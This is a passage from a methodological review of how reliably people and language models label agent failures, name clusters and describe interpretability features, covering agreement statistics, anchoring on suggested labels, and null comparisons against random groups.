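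The figure of 0.88 is an average for the final rounds, and Cemri and colleagues give no first-round figure in their description of the procedure. Agreement started low in another project. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) also built their taxonomy by reading, and sorted failures from research papers and the software platform GitHub into 65 types. Their pilot kappa was only about 0.3 to 0.4, and they then revised the definitions and the rules for borderline cases.

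Cemri and colleagues later had people apply the finished MAST definitions to runs from two other systems, and kappa was 0.79. This is better evidence than the 0.88, because nobody had adjusted the definitions to fit those runs. But the sample was probably very small. The project's public collection of runs labeled by three experts contains 21, which leaves about six for this test.

Samples this small are especially uninformative about rare failures. Information withholding accounts for 0.85% of the failures recorded in the project's full set of 1,642 runs. Fifteen runs with 14 yes-or-no answers each can produce at most 210 failure labels, so at that rate they would contain fewer than two cases of withholding. A high average kappa is therefore almost no evidence that people can recognize withholding consistently.

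### Why newcomers may agree less

Three people who have spent ten hours settling difficult cases share many decisions that may never be added to the written definitions. For instance, they might have agreed that a second login attempt counts as step repetition only if the agent changed nothing. A newcomer would have only the word "unnecessary" in the definition as guidance. Revising the taxonomy can also raise agreement by merging categories that people confuse, which may be sensible but makes the taxonomy less detailed.

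A team that stops once agreement is high may have got there partly by luck. Suppose the team's real agreement never improves, but each round of five runs has a 10% chance of meeting its target anyway. Over three rounds, the team would have a 27% chance of meeting the target at least once (1 − 0.9³).

In *Repair or Resample?*, a separate team (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing MAST with newcomers. The team reduced MAST to four broader categories and applied them to 536 failed runs of agents on web tasks. Three annotators with software backgrounds practiced on labeled examples and then worked independently. They could assign several categories to a run. All three chose exactly the same set for 280 runs (52%), and Fleiss' kappa was 0.574.

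That is a strict measure, because people who agree on three categories and differ on the fourth count as disagreeing. Kappa for individual categories ranged from 0.374 to 0.718 and averaged 0.62, still far below 0.88. The two projects used different runs and somewhat different categories, so inexperience with MAST may not explain the whole gap. But having only four categories and practicing beforehand should have made agreement easier.

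A fourth annotator reviewed every run along with the first three annotators' answers, and wrote a final record of the categories, the main category, the step where the failure began and the type of that step. In 100 of the 536 cases, the final record matched none of the original three. The fourth annotator changed 23 of the 210 records on which all three had agreed completely. These changes may well be improvements, but the final labels depend on one person's judgment, and the published kappas measure agreement only among the first three annotators.

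### Which categories cause disagreement

*The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives similar figures for categories that began as clusters. The researchers gave two language models half of a puzzle each and had them try to solve it by conversation. Another model described what went wrong in 700 failed conversations, and k-means sorted the descriptions into 16 clusters. That model then named the clusters, with vague words such as "verification" and "communicate" banned. The researchers grouped the clusters into four stages of a conversation and defined each stage. Four experts applied the definitions to 100 conversations, half of which had failed.

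The two studies' categories amount to these yes-or-no questions:

| Question for the annotator | Study | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Did a problem during the run remain unresolved? | Luan and colleagues | 0.718 |
| Did the agent violate a constraint of the task? | Luan and colleagues | 0.696 |
| Did the agents combine facts from both halves before deciding? | Sun and colleagues | 0.694 |
| Were the plan, action and outcome inconsistent? | Luan and colleagues | 0.688 |
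| Did either agent ask the other for a specific fact? | Sun and colleagues | 0.650 |
| Did the receiving agent rework the answer before the end? | Sun and colleagues | 0.567 |
| Could every claim be traced to information that an agent had? | Sun and colleagues | 0.398 |
| Did the agent repeat itself or stop making progress? | Luan and colleagues | 0.374 |

Labeling repetition takes judgment because annotators had to decide when persistence became a mistake. Luan and colleagues count it only after it is clear from the run that the current plan can't succeed. They don't count one justified retry or a retry based on new information. Annotators therefore have to judge what the agent should have known at that moment. If they decide that the agent wasn't repeating itself, they can still mark the problem as unresolved, which is a separate category.

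The annotators also seem to have used a different threshold for this category than the person who made the final decisions. On average, two annotators agreed on it for 79% of runs, which, with a kappa of 0.374, implies that a typical annotator applied it to about 21% of runs. In the final records, it is applied to 288 of the 536 runs, or 54%. If the annotators had only made random mistakes, the two rates would probably be much closer.

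For the question about traceable claims, one invented value is enough to change the answer for a whole conversation. An invented value looks like any other statement until someone checks it against the puzzle. If a long conversation contained one and each expert independently had a 70% chance of noticing it, two experts would give the same answer only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), even if they understood the definition identically. Experts can more easily notice that one agent has asked the other a question.

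Names that identify a cause can be hard to apply when the record shows only a symptom. Li and colleagues give the example of a failed tool call. The agent may have supplied a wrong argument, the outside service may have been down, or the reply may have been malformed and the agent failed to check it. Each explanation belongs in a different category. Similarly, Cemri and colleagues point out that if an agent lacks information, it may have ignored that information, another agent may have withheld it, or the system may have lost part of the conversation.

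Building categories from clusters also requires judging which clusters belong together, and an agreement study can easily miss that judgment. Sun and colleagues placed the cluster "failed to confirm wall layout" under asking questions, but "moved without confirming layout" under combining information. The transcripts may justify this, but the names alone don't make the difference clear. The experts only applied the finished definitions, so their kappas don't show whether other people would have grouped the clusters the same way.

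### Does the taxonomy include what people notice?

People could agree perfectly on how to apply a taxonomy's names even if the taxonomy omitted much of what happened. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested for such omissions, using debates in which several models answer a question, see each other's answers and discuss them over several rounds. Their taxonomy combines the two methods of construction. The researchers chose six broad categories in advance, and a language model tagged the errors in 3,211 failed debates. They then clustered the tags that fitted no existing category to identify possible new categories.

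Three annotators described in their own words what had gone wrong in each of 200 randomly sampled failed debates. They hadn't yet seen the taxonomy, so its names couldn't influence them. The researchers then matched the descriptions to the taxonomy. Of the errors the annotators identified, 93.4% fitted one of its detailed labels and 98.1% fitted a broad category.

This is good evidence that the taxonomy covers most of what people notice unprompted. But the percentages also depend on how generously the researchers matched descriptions to labels. The figure for broad categories is less impressive than it looks, because few failures in a debate between models would fall outside all six, which include reasoning, communication, coordination and tool use. Coverage also doesn't show that different annotators noticed the same errors in the same debate.

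Pitre and colleagues then showed the annotators the taxonomy and asked them to choose every label that applied. The researchers measured agreement by Jaccard similarity, the number of labels two people share divided by the number that either used. If one person chooses A, B and C, and another chooses B, C and D, they share two labels out of four and score 0.5. The annotators scored 0.73 for detailed labels and 0.82 for broad categories.

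Unlike kappa, Jaccard similarity does not correct for chance agreement. In the full set of failed debates, 94.9% had a failure to recover from an error, and 83.4% had a problem reaching consensus. Two people who chose those two broad categories every time, without reading anything, would get a perfect score of 1.

Li and colleagues got a very different result when they checked whether MAST could describe the failures in their own data. They judged that 39 of 50 randomly chosen episodes from GitHub had no suitable MAST category. Some of this is by design, since MAST covers failures among cooperating agents and the GitHub episodes also include single agents and broken outside services. When the researchers instead matched whole types of failure to MAST, 33 of the same 50 episodes had no counterpart. The two methods agreed on 36 of the 50 episodes, a kappa of only about 0.32, so deciding whether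 a taxonomy covers a case can be as uncertain as choosing among its names.

### Agreement between people and language models

*How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared people and models on a taxonomy that covers ordinary actions as well as failures. To build it, six of the researchers reviewed 565 sentences from 20 papers about agents, rather than reading agents' runs. The taxonomy has 10 actions, 46 sub-actions and 120 detailed "leaf" categories.

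Two of the researchers discussed 30 further sentences, clarified the definitions and then independently labeled 20 new sentences. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.87 for actions and 0.72 for sub-actions. On 90 quotes from real runs, human agreement was 0.81 for actions but only 0.44 for sub-actions. The first test used researchers' descriptions of agents rather than the agents' own records, so it was a poor guide to how consistently people would apply the taxonomy in its intended use.

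The study also had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro label runs with the same definitions. Each type of comparison used a different sample:

| Level | Two people (90 quotes) | Three models (523 passages) | A person and a model (36 quotes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.66 to 0.79 |
| Sub-action | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.56 to 0.64 |
| Leaf | 0.27 | 0.65 | 0.27 to 0.33 |

At the finest level, the models agreed with each other far more than they agreed with people. They may share a way of applying the definitions that people don't use. The models' agreement figures are also somewhat inflated, because they cover only passages that all three models had picked out as showing some behavior and so leave out disagreements about where a behavior occurred.

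At the middle level, models matched people better than two people matched each other. This could happen if the models followed the definitions fairly well and the people made separate mistakes. But 36 quotes are too few to be confident in this pattern, and it nearly disappears at the finest level.

The broad categories still seem useful for comparing agents. For each of three agents, the three models ranked the ten actions by frequency in almost the same order. Findings based on leaf categories are much less certain. For example, Gao and colleagues found that in 4 of 16 failed runs and 1 of 16 successful ones, an agent recognized that it couldn't check its work but submitted it anyway. Human agreement on leaf categories was 0.27, so another annotator could easily get different counts.

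Li and colleagues also compared a human annotator with a model, DeepSeek-V3.1. The kappa between the two for the type of failure was 0.72 on cases from research papers and 0.81 on cases from GitHub. A second person labeled smaller samples without seeing the earlier labels or the model's answers. This person's agreement with the original annotations was 0.72 for the papers and 0.65 for GitHub.

On GitHub cases, the model matched the original annotations better than a second person did. The model may have been more consistent, but the project also used language-model suggestions as candidate labels, which may have drawn the original annotator toward the model's choices. The second person's figures are therefore the better guide to whether someone else would apply the names in the same way.

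### What a model inherits from its human examples

Cemri and colleagues calibrated OpenAI's o1 model by showing it a few runs that people had already labeled, so that they could use it to apply MAST to all 1,642 runs. Its kappa with the human experts was 0.58 without these examples and rose to 0.77 when it was given them and tested on held-out runs.

The improvement shows that o1 applied the definitions more like these experts did, but it doesn't show that the experts were right. If they consistently labeled justified retries as step repetition, a model well calibrated to their labels would do the same, and its kappa would rise. An annotator limited to MAST's 14 failure modes also can't report any others, however often they occur.

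Even when given examples, o1 made mistakes of its own. It missed 23% of the failures that the experts had marked, and 17% of the failures it reported were ones the experts had not marked. Cemri and colleagues also warn that automatic annotators may confuse failures that have similar symptoms but different causes. A single model can repeat the same misjudgment across a whole dataset, whereas independent mistakes partly cancel out when several people label the same runs.

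The disagreement over repeated or stalled progress shows how much the choice of human labels could matter. A model that learned the first three annotators' threshold would find the problem in about a fifth of Luan and colleagues' runs, while one that learned the fourth's would find it in more than half. Both models could have a high kappa with the labels they were trained to match.

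## Do expectations and suggested names change what analysts see?

A model that learns from human labels picks up the annotators' habits. Labels suggested by a model can also influence the people who review them. Analysts bring their own expectations too, with or without a model's suggestions.

Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to the first information one receives, such as a suggested name. When that information comes from a machine, anchoring overlaps with automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favor information that fits one's beliefs and disregard evidence against them.

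Suppose an analyst suspects that a chatbot flatters its users. The analyst opens clusters about quarrels and relationships, where flattery seems likely, and finds plenty. A cluster of requests for feedback on business plans might contain just as much, but the analyst never opens it. If a model has already named the clusters, the names also affect which ones the analyst opens, since a name like "Drafting complaint messages" doesn't suggest flattery.

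Expectations can then affect how the analyst reads each conversation. "That sounds frustrating" may look like flattery to someone searching for flattery, and like ordinary politeness to someone who isn't. If a name has been suggested, the analyst may approve it instead of coming up with one. Finally, the analyst may check the name by looking only for conversations that fit it.

### Wason's number rule

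*On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (Wason, 1960) shows how that last kind of check can fail. Wason told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule and asked them to discover it. The students wrote down their own sets of three numbers, with a reason for each set, and Wason told them whether each one fitted. They were supposed to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident.

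The rule was "three numbers in increasing order". A student who guesses "numbers that go up by two" might try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24. Both sets fit the real rule too, so the student hears "yes" each time and becomes more confident in a wrong answer. Trying 1, 2, 3 would expose the mistake, because that set breaks the guessed rule and still gets a "yes".

Only six students got the rule right on their first announcement. Another 22 announced a wrong rule first, and one never announced any. For each student, Wason divided the number of sets that conflicted with the student's stated reasons by the number that fitted them. This ratio averaged 1.79 for the six successful students and 0.24 for the 22 others. After Wason told students their rule was wrong, the next set they tried still fitted it in just over half of cases. Three students later announced the same rule again in different words.

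The successful students also tried more sets before answering, about 8 on average compared with 3.7. Wason didn't assign anyone a strategy, so the result doesn't prove that looking for conflicting cases caused their success. More careful students may have done more testing of every kind, including looking for conflicting cases.

An analyst could make the same mistake with the invented complaint cluster. Suppose the analyst names it "Complaints to businesses" and runs new complaints to airlines and gyms through the clustering step. All of them land in the cluster, which seems to confirm the name. The analyst doesn't think to try a complaint about a neighbor, which would also land there and show that the name is too narrow.

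Testing cases that fit the name can still be a good strategy. If the analyst had chosen a name that was too broad, such as "Angry messages", some of the new angry messages would have fallen into other clusters and exposed the error. The strategy fails in Wason's task because the obvious guesses are all narrower than the true rule. Later work, such as *Sensible reasoning in two tasks*, offers explanations of people's behavior in this task that don't rely on confirmation bias.

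### Tom Swift's metal boxes

Wason could tell students when they were wrong, but analysts who name clusters usually get no such feedback. Armstrong (1967), in *Derivation of theory by means of factor analysis*, constructed a case with a known true structure, in which a fictional analyst, Tom Swift, has to classify 63 solid metal boxes. His staff measure 11 properties, including volume, weight and surface area. All 11 can be calculated from five: length, width, thickness, density and cost per pound.

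Swift uses factor analysis, which summarizes many correlated measurements with a smaller number of underlying dimensions, called factors. As with clustering, the analyst supplies the names. It finds three factors, which account for about 91% of the variation. Swift names them after looking at the measurements most strongly related to each:

| Measurements | Swift's name |
|---|---|
| Thickness, volume, surface area, width, weight, total edge length | Compactness |
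| Density, cost per pound | Intensity |
| Length, internal diagonal, cross-sectional area | Shortness |

The label "intensity" makes two properties sound like one, when they only tended to rise together among the nine metals in the collection. When Swift adds measurements such as hardness and melting point, he gets five factors and names them impressiveness, cohesiveness, intensity, transference and length. These names sound like discoveries, and a reader couldn't tell from them that the method has missed the simple underlying structure.

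Armstrong made up both the analyst and the names, so the paper shows that this mistake is possible, not how often real analysts make it. The method also did better when set to four factors, separating length, width and thickness, although it still combined density with cost. Preacher and MacCallum later argued that researchers should replace Swift's routine choices with more appropriate methods. But Swift had no theory he could have used to recognize that the four-factor version was better. *On the Interpretation of Factor Analysis* (Armstrong and Soelberg, 1968) gives another example, in which the factors were easy to interpret even though a reliability check would have shown that they were worthless.

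### How suggested labels shift annotators

No controlled experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested how a suggested name affects what people name a cluster. The closest recent experiments asked people to apply existing labels or correct suggested answers.

The most relevant study is *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), which recruited 410 annotators to label excerpts from community conversations. In the main part, five people labeled each of 200 excerpts about COVID-19 and vaccination, using a fixed list of 20 themes. A theme counted if at least three of the five chose it. Some annotators worked unaided, while others saw GPT-4's suggestions as plain text, as text marked as coming from AI, or as highlighted answers.

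The researchers also scored GPT-4 against the human labels, using F1. This measure combines precision, the share of assigned labels that are correct, with recall, the share of correct labels that were assigned:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three people also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people also chose | 8% | 28–38% |
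| GPT-4's average F1 against the human labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Excerpts labeled "Basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 |

GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns, so its apparent improvement came entirely from the change in the human labels. The suggestions also changed what the data seemed to show about the community. "Basing decisions on data" went from the rarest of three personal motivations for vaccination to a tie for second place. Annotators who saw suggestions felt more confident but didn't work faster.

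GPT-4's suggestions might have led people to accept themes that barely fitted, or they might have helped people notice themes they would have missed. The experiment had no independent correct answers to separate these explanations, so the results don't show whether the suggestions made the labels worse. They do show that approval from five reviewers is weak evidence for a label if all five saw the same suggestion.

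In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check values that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had written the values themselves and planted errors in them. People caught 82% of errors such as wrong digits and about 77% of those where the value came from the wrong year or emissions category, but only 31% of those that required them to understand the rules for what counted. A label that describes the wrong kind of thing may be similarly hard to catch, because the reviewer has to understand what the cluster is supposed to represent.

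Some participants had to enter the right value whenever they rejected a suggested one. They rejected fewer suggestions than the others did, so they missed more errors but also wrongly rejected fewer correct values. Their overall accuracy was no lower. People with more favorable attitudes toward AI missed more errors. Whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong made no clear difference, which is evidence against a lasting first impression of the AI's quality. Everyone saw suggestions, so the experiment can't show how people would have done without them.

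Moving toward a suggestion can also be sensible. Researchers who study advice often measure its influence like this:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If someone first estimates 30%, sees advice of 50% and settles on 40%, they have given the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of about 0.5 is generally reasonable when the advice is well intentioned and independent of the first estimate.

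In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with advice from an AI that was not a language model. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the AI's advice had nearly as much weight as the experts' own first estimates. Accuracy improved overall, but in about 7% of cases, an expert replaced a correct first judgment with a wrong one after incorrect advice. Some of those changes would probably have happened without the advice, since people's estimates vary from one occasion to another.

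Two smaller comparisons found little effect from suggestions. *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026), a study of hate speech, found almost the same agreement between annotators with a model's hints (kappa 0.59) as without them (0.57). But this measures whether annotators agreed with each other, not whether they moved toward the model. *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) reports that two annotators' agreement with a model, and with each other, fell only slightly when they no longer saw its labels. They first worked on only 40 short texts and had no written definitions of the labels.

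Replacing human reviewers with language models doesn't remove the problem, because names can also sway models that act as judges. In *Structured but Fragile* (2026), which concerns cybersecurity decisions, a weak defender's average score rose by 1.68 points when the researchers called it the "optimal defender". Calling a strong one a "poor strategy" lowered its score by 0.44. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) tested five models on pairs of summaries written by a single language model. When the researchers falsely credited one summary in each pair to a different kind of system, 29% to 51% of the judges' decisions, measured by probability, shifted in the direction that the false credit favored.

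### Finding topics with a model's list in view

The experiment closest to cluster naming is *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), which asked four policy experts to find and name the topics in interviews about AI policy in India. Two experts worked from the transcripts alone. The other two also had GPT-4's list of 22 topics and its labels for each paragraph.

After each pair combined its lists, the unaided pair had 27 topics and the aided pair had 12. The aided experts mostly merged or removed GPT-4's topics and added few of their own. At first they questioned GPT-4's broad labels, but they became more comfortable with them as they worked.

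The gap between 27 and 12 probably exaggerates the effect of the list, because the two pairs combined their topics differently. The unaided experts individually found 14 and 21 topics, and the aided experts found 14 and 12. The unaided pair kept every topic that either had found, while the aided pair cut their combined 20 topics to 12. With only two people in each group, differences in working style could also explain much of the gap.

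The number of topics is also a poor measure of their quality. But all four experts then agreed on a final list of 20, and five of those topics were missing from GPT-4's list. One was "Policing and Surveillance", which the experts strongly defended even though it covered only a small part of the interviews. An analyst who only edits a model's list could easily leave out a topic like this.

In a second stage, the experts applied the final list to new interviews, each working once with GPT-4's suggestions and once without. Their average agreement with GPT-4 (kappa) was 0.44 without suggestions and 0.72 with them, and was higher with suggestions for all four interviews. They also worked more than twice as fast with suggestions. This stage provides better evidence of influence than the first because every expert worked under both conditions, but it tested applying names rather than inventing them.

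### Experts who checked feature labels

In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied people checking machine-written descriptions of sparse autoencoder features. Three experts used the researchers' software to judge 16,384 features from Google's Gemma-2-9b model. The software showed activating examples for each feature, descriptions from three language models, and groups of similar phrases from those descriptions.

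Each expert spent about two hours judging features, and gave between 85 and 106 of them a final category by hand. A classifier then learned from these judgments and labeled the rest. The experts' final results looked like this:

| Category | Meaning | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-Explained | The descriptions capture what the examples share | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
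| Noisy Activation | The examples have no coherent pattern | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |
| Missed Syntax | The descriptions omit a shared pattern in wording or spelling | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Missed Context | The descriptions omit a shared topic or tone | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| Incoherent Splitting | Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | 57 | 18 | 42 |

The experts broadly agreed on how common the two largest categories were, but not on Missed Syntax. The classifier expanded Expert 1's three hand-labeled features in that category to 70, and Expert 2's six to 1,187. A few early decisions about a category's boundary can therefore determine the labels of a thousand features that nobody has examined.

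Kappa between pairs of experts ranged from 0.481 to 0.663. The experts differed mainly in how strict they were when deciding between Well-Explained and Noisy Activation. The paper's counts imply that any two experts judged only 16 to 25 of the same features by hand. If the kappas were calculated from those features, the samples were very small.

Kim and colleagues also compared the experts' labels with a reference set of 233 features, all of which at least one expert had judged by hand. They used macro-F1, which calculates F1 separately for each category and averages the results, so that rare categories count as much as common ones:

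| Labels | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| One expert's manual labels | 0.60–0.65 |
| One expert's propagated labels, from the classifier | 0.23–0.29 |
| One expert's manual and propagated labels together | 0.37–0.41 |
| Two experts' labels pooled | 0.50–0.54 |
| Three experts' labels pooled | 0.62 |
| Rules based on automatic scores, with no expert | 0.36 |

Most of the large apparent gain from pooling came from replacing the classifier's labels with manual ones. With all three experts, every feature in the reference set had a manual label. That replacement produced a net gain of 158 correct labels across the three sessions, while majority voting added only 9. The pooled score of 0.62 is about the same as the score for one expert's manual labels, and it is weak evidence about the other 16,151 features, which have only propagated labels. Those features may be easier to label than the ones in the reference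 set, which the software selected for the experts because they were difficult.

The reference labels aren't an independent standard either. One researcher and Claude Opus 4.8 each labeled the features, and the researcher chose the final labels after reading the model's reasons. The researcher couldn't see the experts' labels, which prevented one source of bias. But the model's reasons could have influenced the final choices, much as GPT-4's suggestions influenced Schroeder and colleagues' annotators. The two rarest categories had only 16 and 11 features in the reference set, so a few of these choices could noticeably change macro-F1.

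Expert 2 read the phrases from the machine's descriptions before looking at the examples. For one feature, the phrase was "missing". The expert searched the examples for that idea, found few matches and decided that the description needed revision. Later, the expert looked more closely, noticed paraphrases such as "citation omitted" and changed the label to Well-Explained. Expert 2 reversed two other labels similarly. The experts who usually formed their own idea from the examples first had no such reversals, and Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to anchoring.

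This explanation is plausible, but three experts are too few to establish it. They also chose their own working order, judged mostly different features and may have differed in how willing they were to revise a decision. The suggestion led Expert 2 to reject a good description rather than accept a bad one, apparently because the expert took the suggested word too literally. Suggestions didn't always mislead the experts. When Expert 1 couldn't find a pattern in one feature's examples, the suggested phrase "careful examination of records" provided an idea to test, which the expert then rejected.

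### When prior knowledge helps

An analyst without expectations would often miss real patterns. Expert 1 compared a feature that was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", with another that was active only on "state". The first seemed to cover every such word except "state", so the boundary between the two was arbitrary. Each feature's description was accurate on its own, so someone who didn't know that sparse autoencoders can split concepts this way would have had little reason to compare them.

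Armstrong likewise used the Tom Swift example to argue for more prior theory. If Swift had first written down that he expected length, width, thickness, density and cost to be separate dimensions, he could have recognized that the four-factor result was the better one and that it still failed to separate density from cost. Making a prediction in advance helps an analyst notice both matches and failures, because a theory made up afterward can be adjusted to fit whatever the method produces.

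Knowledge of the subject can also help people resist a bad suggestion. In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, experts with more professional experience relied less on the AI. *Human-AI Collaborative Inductive Thematic Analysis* (2026) describes researchers who treated a model's labels for interview material as provisional. One rejected the label "Professional (dis)engagement" because the person interviewed was still committed to their work. But this study was small and had no comparison group working without the model, and people may not notice the suggestions that do influence them.

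A model can also help find cases that people overlook. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators looked for clues about speakers in short texts. The researchers then rechecked texts on which the annotators and a model had disagreed. The human labels were usually correct but often included only about half of the cases they should have. One missed case was an Italian text meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which suggests that the speaker is vegetarian. The share of missed cases was probably lower across the full collection, since the rechecked texts were chosen for disagreement.

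### Remedies and the evidence for them

Some experimental evidence supports looking at the examples before seeing any suggested label. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) reports an experiment in which 312 people made numerical estimates. Their estimates averaged 51% of the way from the anchor to the true value when they saw the anchor before the relevant information, and 68% when they saw it afterward. The paper gives an effect size of 0.52 standard deviations, although the published averages and spreads would imply about 0.8 for two separate groups. The order mattered in either case, but the experiment tested numbers rather than names.

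Kim and colleagues recommend the same order for feature descriptions, and *WhoSaidIt* used it, revealing the model's answers only after the annotators had given their own. Annotators can then use the model's answers to catch omissions, and there is still a record of what they thought without them. An analyst naming clusters could write down a provisional name before seeing the machine's. Comparing the provisional and final names would also show how often the suggestion changed the result. The main drawback is the extra time. The two annotators in *Divide, Cache, Conquer* took about 50% longer when they couldn't see the model's labels.

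Blinding means hiding information that could influence a judgment, such as who or what wrote a name. *Structured but Fragile* therefore uses neutral names for the defenders in its main evaluation. Hiding only the source of a label may not be enough. Schroeder and colleagues' annotators adopted GPT-4's suggestions at similar rates whether or not they were told the suggestions came from AI, so the suggested labels themselves seem to have had most of the influence.

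Schroeder and colleagues propose showing analysts alternatives instead of a single set of suggestions, but they didn't test this. With two rival names for the complaint cluster, an analyst would have to look for conversations that fit one and not the other. The names need to come from different evidence, because two names based on the same summaries would both omit the chatbot's tendency to side with users.

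The main evidence for deliberately seeking counterexamples is that Wason's successful students sought them much more often than the others. For a cluster, counterexamples are members that don't fit the name and outside conversations that do. Deciding beforehand what would count as a counterexample helps, because otherwise an analyst who likes the name "Drafting complaint messages" can count a polite request to a landlord as a complaint when it appears inside the cluster but not when it appears outside.

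## Would meaningless groups also get convincing names?

Looking for counterexamples tests one name at a time, but researchers can also test a whole naming procedure by running it on meaningless groups, such as conversations grouped at random. If it produces names for these groups that are as convincing as those for the discovered clusters, a convincing name is not evidence that a cluster is real.

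This is called a null comparison. The strength of the evidence depends on a ratio:

strength of evidence = share of meaningful groups that get a convincing name / share of meaningless groups that get one

Suppose half of an algorithm's clusters are meaningful, and raters approve the names of 95% of those. If they would also approve the names of 90% of meaningless clusters, their approval raises the probability that a cluster is meaningful from 50% to only 51%. If they would approve the names of just 10%, it raises the probability to 90%. A high approval rate is therefore hard to interpret until the same raters have judged names for random groups.

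A fair comparison changes only the grouping. With the invented archive of 2,000 conversations, an analyst could randomly assign the conversations to groups of the original sizes and keep the same summaries, naming prompt and raters. The raters shouldn't know which groups are random. A language model might name one of the random groups "Requests for help with everyday tasks", which would describe nearly every conversation in the group but also nearly every other conversation in the archive.

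### Random clusters of Twitter bios

Miller and Alexander (2024), in *Human-Interpretable Clustering of Short-Text Using Large Language Models*, made this comparison with 38,639 Twitter bios, the short descriptions users write of themselves. All the users had mentioned Trump during two days in September 2020. The researchers used four methods, each of which sorted the bios into ten clusters. The first was LDA, the word-based method that Nguyen and colleagues used on moral dilemmas. The second and third turned each bio into a vector and clustered the vectors. One used doc2vec, which learned its vectors from the bios alone, and the other used MiniLM, a small language model already trained on other text. The fourth method assigned bios to clusters at random.

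For each of the 40 clusters, 39 people recruited online saw ten common words and 20 bios, without knowing which method had produced the cluster. They wrote a name, or "None" if they thought no name was possible. ChatGPT named each cluster 39 times under similar instructions.

ChatGPT never answered "None", although it had 390 opportunities with the random clusters alone. People sometimes gave that answer, and did so more often for the random, LDA and doc2vec clusters than for the MiniLM ones. The paper reports the human rates only in a chart. The researchers read 40 to 50 bios from each cluster and found no meaningful names for the random ones.

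These are some of the names that ChatGPT gave in one run. The last column counts words that were clearly more common in the cluster than in the whole collection:

| Method | ChatGPT's name | Distinctive words |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Political Interests and Personal Identities | 1 |
| Random | Diverse Political and Personal Interests | 1 |
| Random | American Politics and Personal Interests | 0 |
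| MiniLM | Patriotic Trump Supporters | 224 |
| MiniLM | Creative Professionals and Enthusiasts | 230 |
| MiniLM | Eclectic Personal Expressions | 191 |

Each random cluster's name sounds reasonable on its own, but the names are interchangeable. They are roughly accurate, since people who tweet about Trump tend to mention politics in their bios, but they describe the whole collection and so can't distinguish one cluster from another.

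"Eclectic Personal Expressions" sounds just as vague, but that cluster had 191 distinctive words. Most of the human reviewers couldn't name it either. A poor name is weak evidence that a cluster is meaningless, because its members may share something that is hard to put into words.

Miller and Alexander also measured how distinctive the names were. For each cluster, they pooled the words from all 39 names and compared the pool with those of other clusters using Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two pools contain the same words in the same proportions and rises as they differ. A cluster's score was its divergence from the most similar other cluster. Both people and ChatGPT gave MiniLM's clusters the most distinctive names. ChatGPT's names for the random clusters were less distinctive than people's, which is the better result because random clusters have no real differences to name.

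The researchers suggest that ChatGPT was less prone to seeing patterns in noise. But 39 people also vary more in their wording than 39 runs of one model, so two pools of human names would differ somewhat even if the clusters were identical. ChatGPT always supplied a name, so a reader can't tell from a single name that a group is meaningless. The low scores show up only when someone compares names across clusters. A newer model might decline more often, but researchers would need to test that with their own random groups.

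Asking people whether a cluster seems coherent can give misleading results too. Reviewers rated the word lists from random clusters highly, with little difference between the four methods. Their confidence in their own names did more to separate MiniLM's clusters from random ones. But this was a pattern in the average of 39 people. The reliability of that average was 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which implies a reliability for one reviewer of

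0.90 / (39 − 38 × 0.90) ≈ 0.19

One analyst's confidence in a name is therefore a poor guide to how confident others would be.

Comparison with random groups is also a weak test. Cutting a continuous spread of conversations into ten pieces would produce clusters with their own vocabulary, even if there were no natural boundaries between the pieces. Beating random groups therefore shows that a clustering follows something in the text, but not that the text contains separate kinds of thing. Reviewers rated the doc2vec clusters below even the random ones. One doc2vec cluster grouped bios that used rare words, a pattern the reviewers had little chance of noticing.

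### Features from models that learned nothing

For features, a null comparison can randomize the language model itself. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes. A model first turns each token into a vector, called its embedding, and its remaining weights then transform that vector layer by layer. The researchers trained new sparse autoencoders on five versions of each model:

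| Version | Embeddings | Other weights | Label scores for the largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained | Well above chance |
| Randomized, embeddings kept | Trained | Random | Similar to trained |
| Fully randomized | Random | Random | Similar to trained |
| Before training | Original starting values | Original starting values | Similar to trained |
| Noise control | New random vector each time a token appears | Trained | Near chance |

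The random numbers in the two randomized versions had the same mean and variance as the trained weights they replaced. A language model wrote and scored labels for 100 features from each autoencoder.

In the largest model (6.9 billion parameters), the score curves for the trained and randomized versions overlap. In the smallest (70 million), features from the randomized versions scored noticeably lower. In an earlier experiment on single-layer models, which Heap and colleagues cite, label scores also separated trained models from random ones. So the problem doesn't arise in every model, but a high average score alone doesn't show that a model has learned the concepts in the labels.

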